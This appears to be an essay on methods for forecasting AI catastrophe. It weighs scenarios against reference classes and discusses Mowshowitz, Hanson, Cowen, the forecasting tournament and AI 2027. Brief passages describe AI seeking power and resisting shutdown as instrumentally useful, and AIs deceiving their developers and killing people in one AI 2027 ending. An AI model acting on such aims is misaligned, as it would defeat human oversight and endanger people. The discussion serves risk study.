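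One improbable story about a general danger is not a reason to reject the danger. Loss of control could be likely even if every detailed account of it is nearly certain to be wrong. Scenarios give weaker support for a specific probability, because the forecaster doesn't sample them at random. People imagine what is dramatic, recent or easy to narrate. If eight of someone's ten scenarios end in catastrophe, that may reflect only the kind of stories they find easy to write. Scenarios are therefore more useful for finding mechanisms and missing steps than for estimating probability. One useful precaution is to delete the colourful details, estimate the ending's probability again, and check that it hasn't fallen.

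### The forecaster's habits

Wishful thinking is easiest to see where someone in the scenario does the right thing at exactly the right moment for no stated reason. An assumption of normality is harder to spot because the forecaster usually leaves it unstated. For example, a scenario might have AGIs doing most of the work while wages, elections and police forces carry on as before. A forecaster can check for this by asking what keeps each of them going after the change.

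Social pressure affects which answers people are willing to give. Mowshowitz asks whether people are allowed to disagree with experts, and whether everyone who warns of doom must "automatically" be wrong. A forecaster can check for this pressure by writing down an estimate before learning what colleagues think, then asking what evidence explains any later change. Moving towards the views of better-informed people can be sensible, but changing an estimate to avoid embarrassment is a mistake, and people who expect doom make it as well as those who don't.

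If the AGI in a scenario seeks power out of resentment, or a handful of heroes defeat it at the last minute, the forecaster has probably borrowed the idea from a film. *If you wish to make an apple pie you must first* observes that a power-hungry machine is a natural way to create conflict in fiction, but then gives an argument that sufficiently advanced AI might seek power anyway, because money, computers and freedom from being switched off are useful for almost any goal.

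People also change one belief and forget to update others that depend on it. Someone who moves the expected arrival of AGI from 2060 to 2030 has removed thirty years in which researchers might have solved alignment and governments might have passed laws, so the parts of the forecast that relied on those years should change too. Likewise, someone who learns that an alignment method works better than expected should revise every later step that assumed it would fail.

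All these checks apply to pessimists. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* looks for gaps in the usual argument for catastrophe, but allows that other writers may already have filled some of them. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book praised its persuasive prose but judged its thesis unproven and dependent on three open questions.

Mowshowitz asks whether people should assume by default that everything will be fine or that everything is doomed, and whether those who claim safety should have to give the same kind of scenario as those who claim danger. These questions apply to both sides, but he examines the optimists much more closely. *The Crux List* names more than twenty separate reasons why an attempt at alignment might fail, and includes only a short group of questions on the possibility that alignment is easy. It answers the many proposals that begin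 "can't we just" with a joke about "uncountably infinite examples" of bad ideas. A forecaster who already expects catastrophe will therefore have to supply most of the questions that challenge that view.

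## When to trust a scenario and when to trust past cases

When past cases conflict with a scenario that a forecaster has checked, two questions help decide how far to believe the scenario. Did people learn the rule of thumb they are relying on in conditions like the ones ahead? And are they using instinct at a step where they could work out the mechanism? People learned the rule that "new technology creates as many jobs as it destroys" from machines that could do only part of what a worker does. The rule may hold for AGI too, but someone has to explain which jobs would remain and why an employer would give them to a person.

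### Theses and Christmas shopping

The best evidence for the outside view comes from people predicting when they will finish things. In 1994 the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross reported on 37 students completing their honours theses. On average the students expected to need 34 days, and they took 56. Even when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as it possibly could, they estimated 49 days on average. Only about three in ten finished by the date they had predicted. Psychologists call this kind of underestimate the planning fallacy.

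Yudkowsky (2017), in *Blind Empiricism*, describes a 2002 study by the same researchers. People asked to explain in detail where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group, asked only for a date, expected to finish four days before on average. Both groups finished about three days before. In another case, students expected to complete assignments ten days ahead of the deadline and completed them one day ahead. When asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they answered "one day before deadline", so they could have forecast correctly from memory.

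These results are awkward for scenario writers, because the first group of shoppers went through the events, as Mowshowitz recommends, and their forecast got worse. But the shoppers were describing their own plans, and people tend to leave out of a plan whatever would spoil it. The results therefore apply most directly to steps that someone in the scenario has planned. If a laboratory expects to finish its safety tests before a release, the forecaster should find out how late its earlier tests ran.

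### Three kinds of economy

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, applies the outside view on a much larger scale. In his 2008 essay "Economics of the Singularity", he estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Farming therefore made growth nearly 280 times faster, and industry made it another 60 times faster. If a third transition sped up growth by a similar factor, the economy would double every three weeks to three months.

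This startling forecast shows that someone can reason from past cases without assuming that life will go on as normal. But Hanson has only two transitions to work from, and his calculation gives a growth rate but not who would own the new economy or whether people would survive in it.

Yudkowsky argued with Hanson about this in blog posts in 2008 and 2009. He accepted that the outside view, which predicts from past cases, works better when the new case is the same kind as the old ones, as with one year's Christmas shopping and the next. He did not think the arrival of smarter-than-human AI was the same kind of event as anything people had seen before. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, he writes that if he had seen the outcome of a hundred planets in roughly our situation, he would be talking about those planets. Without them, he falls back on what he calls the "Weak Inside View", which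 draws loose conclusions about the direction of events from their causes, without dates or exact rates. He concedes that being specific at all can bias a forecast, compared with imagining a typical case.

### Who should reason from a model?

By 2017 Yudkowsky was worried that people misuse the outside view almost as soon as they learn about it. He had in mind readers of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that political experts with one big theory forecast substantially worse, on average, than experts who drew on many small observations. He thought some of these readers had concluded that it was unsafe to have a theory at all. His remedy was to state a theory's prediction before seeing an experiment's result, and to drop the theory if the prediction fails. He admitted that most people find dropping the theory very hard.

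Sarah Constantin, a commenter on his essay, offered a more practical test. She trusts herself to fix a computer program by thinking about it, because she is a decent data scientist. When she sets her freelance prices, she guesses and then finds out what people will pay, because she is not a businesswoman. By this test, a person's record with a kind of problem should determine how far they trust their own model of it. That gives people less reason to trust their scenarios about AGI, since nobody has a record of predicting what AGIs do. But some people do have a record with parts of the problem, such as how companies behave in a race or how quickly regulators act.

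A model of people's incentives can sometimes produce good forecasts without much local knowledge. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, in Cato Unbound's *Fox-Hedging or Knowing* (2011), recalls telling an investment group in May 2010 that Hosni Mubarak's regime in Egypt faced replacement within a year, especially by the Muslim Brotherhood. He relied on a game-theoretic model rather than deep knowledge of Egyptian history or culture. The model implied that a revolution was becoming more likely to succeed and more rewarding, while its expected costs were not rising. Mubarak fell in February 2011. The army took over first, and the Brotherhood's candidate won the presidency in 2012. The forecast was impressive, but one success reported by the forecaster himself doesn't show how often his forecasts failed.

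Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thought the term "outside view" confused the whole argument. In his 2021 post "Taboo 'Outside View'", he pointed out that people used it for comparing a case with a reference class, extending a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for a known bias, deferring to the majority and distrusting anything that sounds weird. He advised them to name the method they meant instead. People may say they are taking the outside view when they compare a task with very similar past tasks, or when they dismiss a scenario because it sounds like science fiction. The thesis and shopping studies support only the comparison with similar tasks.

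### Choosing the past cases

Even a forecaster who uses only reference classes has to pick one. Freitas-Groff (2023) wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had yet tried to pick one for the risk from superhuman AGI, largely because such a system would be unprecedented. The comparisons he collected include the effects of human intelligence, corporations and the most advanced AI systems of the time. The table below gives an illustrative reading of some possible classes.

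| Past cases | What usually happened | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|
| New technologies, such as electricity | Upheaval, then greater wealth, with people still in charge | Electricity has no aims |
| Humans and other animals | Humans took the land they wanted, and many species died out | Animals did not design humans or choose when to release them |
| Better-armed peoples meeting others | The weaker side often lost its land and its independence | Both sides were human, and disease did much of the killing |
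| Corporations | They gained great power, and governments kept some hold on them | Corporations need people to do their work |

The choice of past cases largely determines the forecast. Suppose a forecaster counts twenty major technologies, none of which ended human control, and five meetings between a more capable group and a less capable one, in four of which the weaker group lost control of its future. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary case of each outcome, so that an outcome missing from a short record still gets a probability above zero. The rule puts the chance that humans lose control to AI at 1 in 22, or about 5%, based on the technologies, and 5 in 7, or 71%, based on the meetings. Weighting the two classes equally gives 38%, while giving the technologies nine-tenths of the weight gives 11%.

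The forecaster can't get those weights from the past cases. They depend on whether an AGI would behave more like a tool or more like a rival, and judging that requires thinking about how such systems work and what they would do. The technology class would also contain no human extinctions even if the risk had been considerable, because nobody would have survived to record one.

Mowshowitz uses past cases to judge single steps in a scenario. In *Stages of Survival*, he considers a plan to contain uncontrolled AGIs through international enforcement, and notes that similar efforts against software with no intelligence have had limited success. This comparison is much closer than the one between AGI and electricity, because containing AGIs and containing such software both involve finding and removing unwanted programs that can copy themselves. The main difference is that the AGI is more intelligent,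 which makes the job harder.

### Tyler Cowen and the printing press

Tyler Cowen, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, rejects both ways of forecasting a change this large. In March 2023 he wrote on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that most people alive had known only an unusually stable stretch of history and that AI would end it. Nobody at the time foresaw what the printing press would do, and he thought nobody could foresee the effects of AI either. He therefore gave little weight to long arguments that end in extinction. He added that people who reason about the future from a blank slate grow gloomier the longer they talk, because destroying things is easier than creating them. He favoured going ahead with AI development.

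Mowshowitz published a long reply within days. He agreed that the details were unpredictable, but he thought people could still say something about what happens when they build systems more capable than themselves and let them compete for resources. He also didn't see why ignorance should be reassuring. The blogger Scott Alexander made the same point in his own post, where he gave the name "safe uncertainty fallacy" to the argument that because nobody can tell what will happen, it will be fine.

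Cowen is right that the details of how a new technology will change the world are hard to predict. A printer in 1460 might have guessed that books would become cheap and heresy harder to suppress, but could hardly have foreseen the Thirty Years' War. A forecaster of AI catastrophe needs only a broad prediction like the printer's, provided it is about the right thing. Cowen's advice to go ahead with AI also depends on a forecast. If nobody can predict anything about where AI leads, that includes whether its benefits will outweigh the harm. He thinks they probably will, and his confidence seems to come from how earlier technologies turned out.

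In the talk *Will AI end everything*, the researcher Katja Grace tells people who find the danger too abstract that this is like calling the Second World War abstract in 1935 because it hadn't happened yet. Her comparison shows that we shouldn't ignore a danger just because it hasn't happened yet, but it doesn't show that the risk is large, since people have also feared many wars that never came.

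### What the forecasting tournament found

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether good forecasters and subject experts could reach agreement about such dangers by debating them. It ran from June to October 2022, according to Open Philanthropy. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 80 experts on various threats to humanity. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, and could win money for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. These were the median estimates for AI by 2100.

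| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |

Months of argument barely narrowed the gap. In 2025 the institute scored the questions whose answers were known by then, including four about AI. Three were about scores on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY), and the fourth was whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

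| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, but this doesn't establish that the experts are also closer to the truth about extinction. Across all the scored questions, on AI and other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute found no clear relationship between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risk. Someone can underestimate how quickly AI will improve and still be right that people will keep it under control.

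Distance in time is also a problem. In a class that Edge (2015) published, Tetlock reported that superforecasters were about as accurate 400 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were 80 days ahead. He added that earlier tournaments had shown how hard it is to answer questions about the next five years. In 2022, the end of the century was about 70 times as far away as those 400 days.

Waiting until 2100 would not settle which estimate is right. Humanity has a 99.6% chance of surviving if the true risk of extinction is 0.38%, and a 97% chance if it is 3%. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should, after seeing humanity survive, give the lower one only about a 51% chance of being right. Extinction would be much stronger evidence for the higher figure, but nobody would be alive to be rewarded for predicting it.

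### AI 2027

Kokotajlo has done more than most people to test scenarios. In August 2021 he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story in which chatbots become popular and companies spend enormous sums on training. He got much of that right, but overstated how far AI propaganda would split the internet into hostile camps. In April 2025 he, Alexander and three colleagues published "AI 2027", in which a fictional American company automates its own research during 2027 and has AI far beyond human ability by the end of the year. In one ending the company races on and its AIs kill nearly everyone, and in the other it slows down and a small group of people keeps control.

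The authors said in the podcast *2027 Intelligence Explosion* that they wanted at least one concrete account of how AGI could arrive within three years and superintelligence within five. The heads of AI companies were talking about these timelines, and listeners who knew only the chatbots of the day thought the idea was crazy. The authors also invited other people to write alternatives. In *A Medium Scenario*, Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez (2025) responded with a future that is dangerous without superintelligence. They expected to be wrong about details and "very probably" about larger matters too, and they toned down some of their predictions about robots in a later edition.

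In early 2026 Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, graded its scenario's predictions for 2025. Measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and most of the predictions without numbers were on track. The scenario predicted that by mid-2025 the best systems would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but they scored about 75%. The organisation was grading its own work, though anyone can check its grades against published scores.

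The scenario has AI matching the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would take 35 months, until March 2028. But AI systems improved faster in 2026, so a calculation based only on 2025 probably puts the date too late.

The result is respectable for such a detailed forecast, but it covers the easiest part of the story to predict, since anyone could have extended the existing trends in benchmark scores. The two endings also share every event until the autumn of 2027, so a match with 2025 and 2026 supports the ending in which people survive as much as the one in which they die. The endings differ in whether the company notices that its AIs are deceiving it and in what it does then, and benchmark scores give no evidence about either.

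### Laboratories and everyone else

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most developed recent case for using past technologies to forecast AI. They argued that the effects of AI would arrive as fast as people and organisations change. Factories took about four decades to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers.

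In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander predicts that superhuman AI will probably exist before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy. He argues that in many fields AI went from "dumber than a child" to expert level in a few years, and that the remaining distance to the top geniuses is shorter. He also relies on past cases, chess and Go, where he says computers took only a few years to go from beating some professionals to beating everyone. Go took under two years, which fits his claim well. Chess fits less well, because a computer first beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988 but did not win a match against the world champion until 1997.

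The two sides are partly talking about different events. The slow adoption of electricity is a good guide to AI's effect on wages and productivity, which depend on what millions of firms do. It is not much help in predicting the decisive steps in a scenario like AI 2027, which happen inside one company that is eager to use its own product. It becomes relevant again when the AI needs factories, robots and power stations, unless the AI can get these built much faster than people could.

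Alexander expects an even shorter gap mainly because AI could improve itself. A reader commenting on *The Crux List*, a companion post to Mowshowitz's, worked through an example of self-improvement, which people usually picture only vaguely as runaway growth. In the example, a system starts 1,000 points below the average person on a scale of good decision-making. It finds its first 100-point improvement in a week, and each further one takes five times as long as the last. The system improves itself without limit, but the reader's point was that it would be little cause for worry. It would need about 47,000 years to make the ten improvements that bring it to an average person's level. The example was a response to another commenter's definition of AGI. That commenter conceded that natural selection would also meet the definition, and added a time limit of a few years to it.
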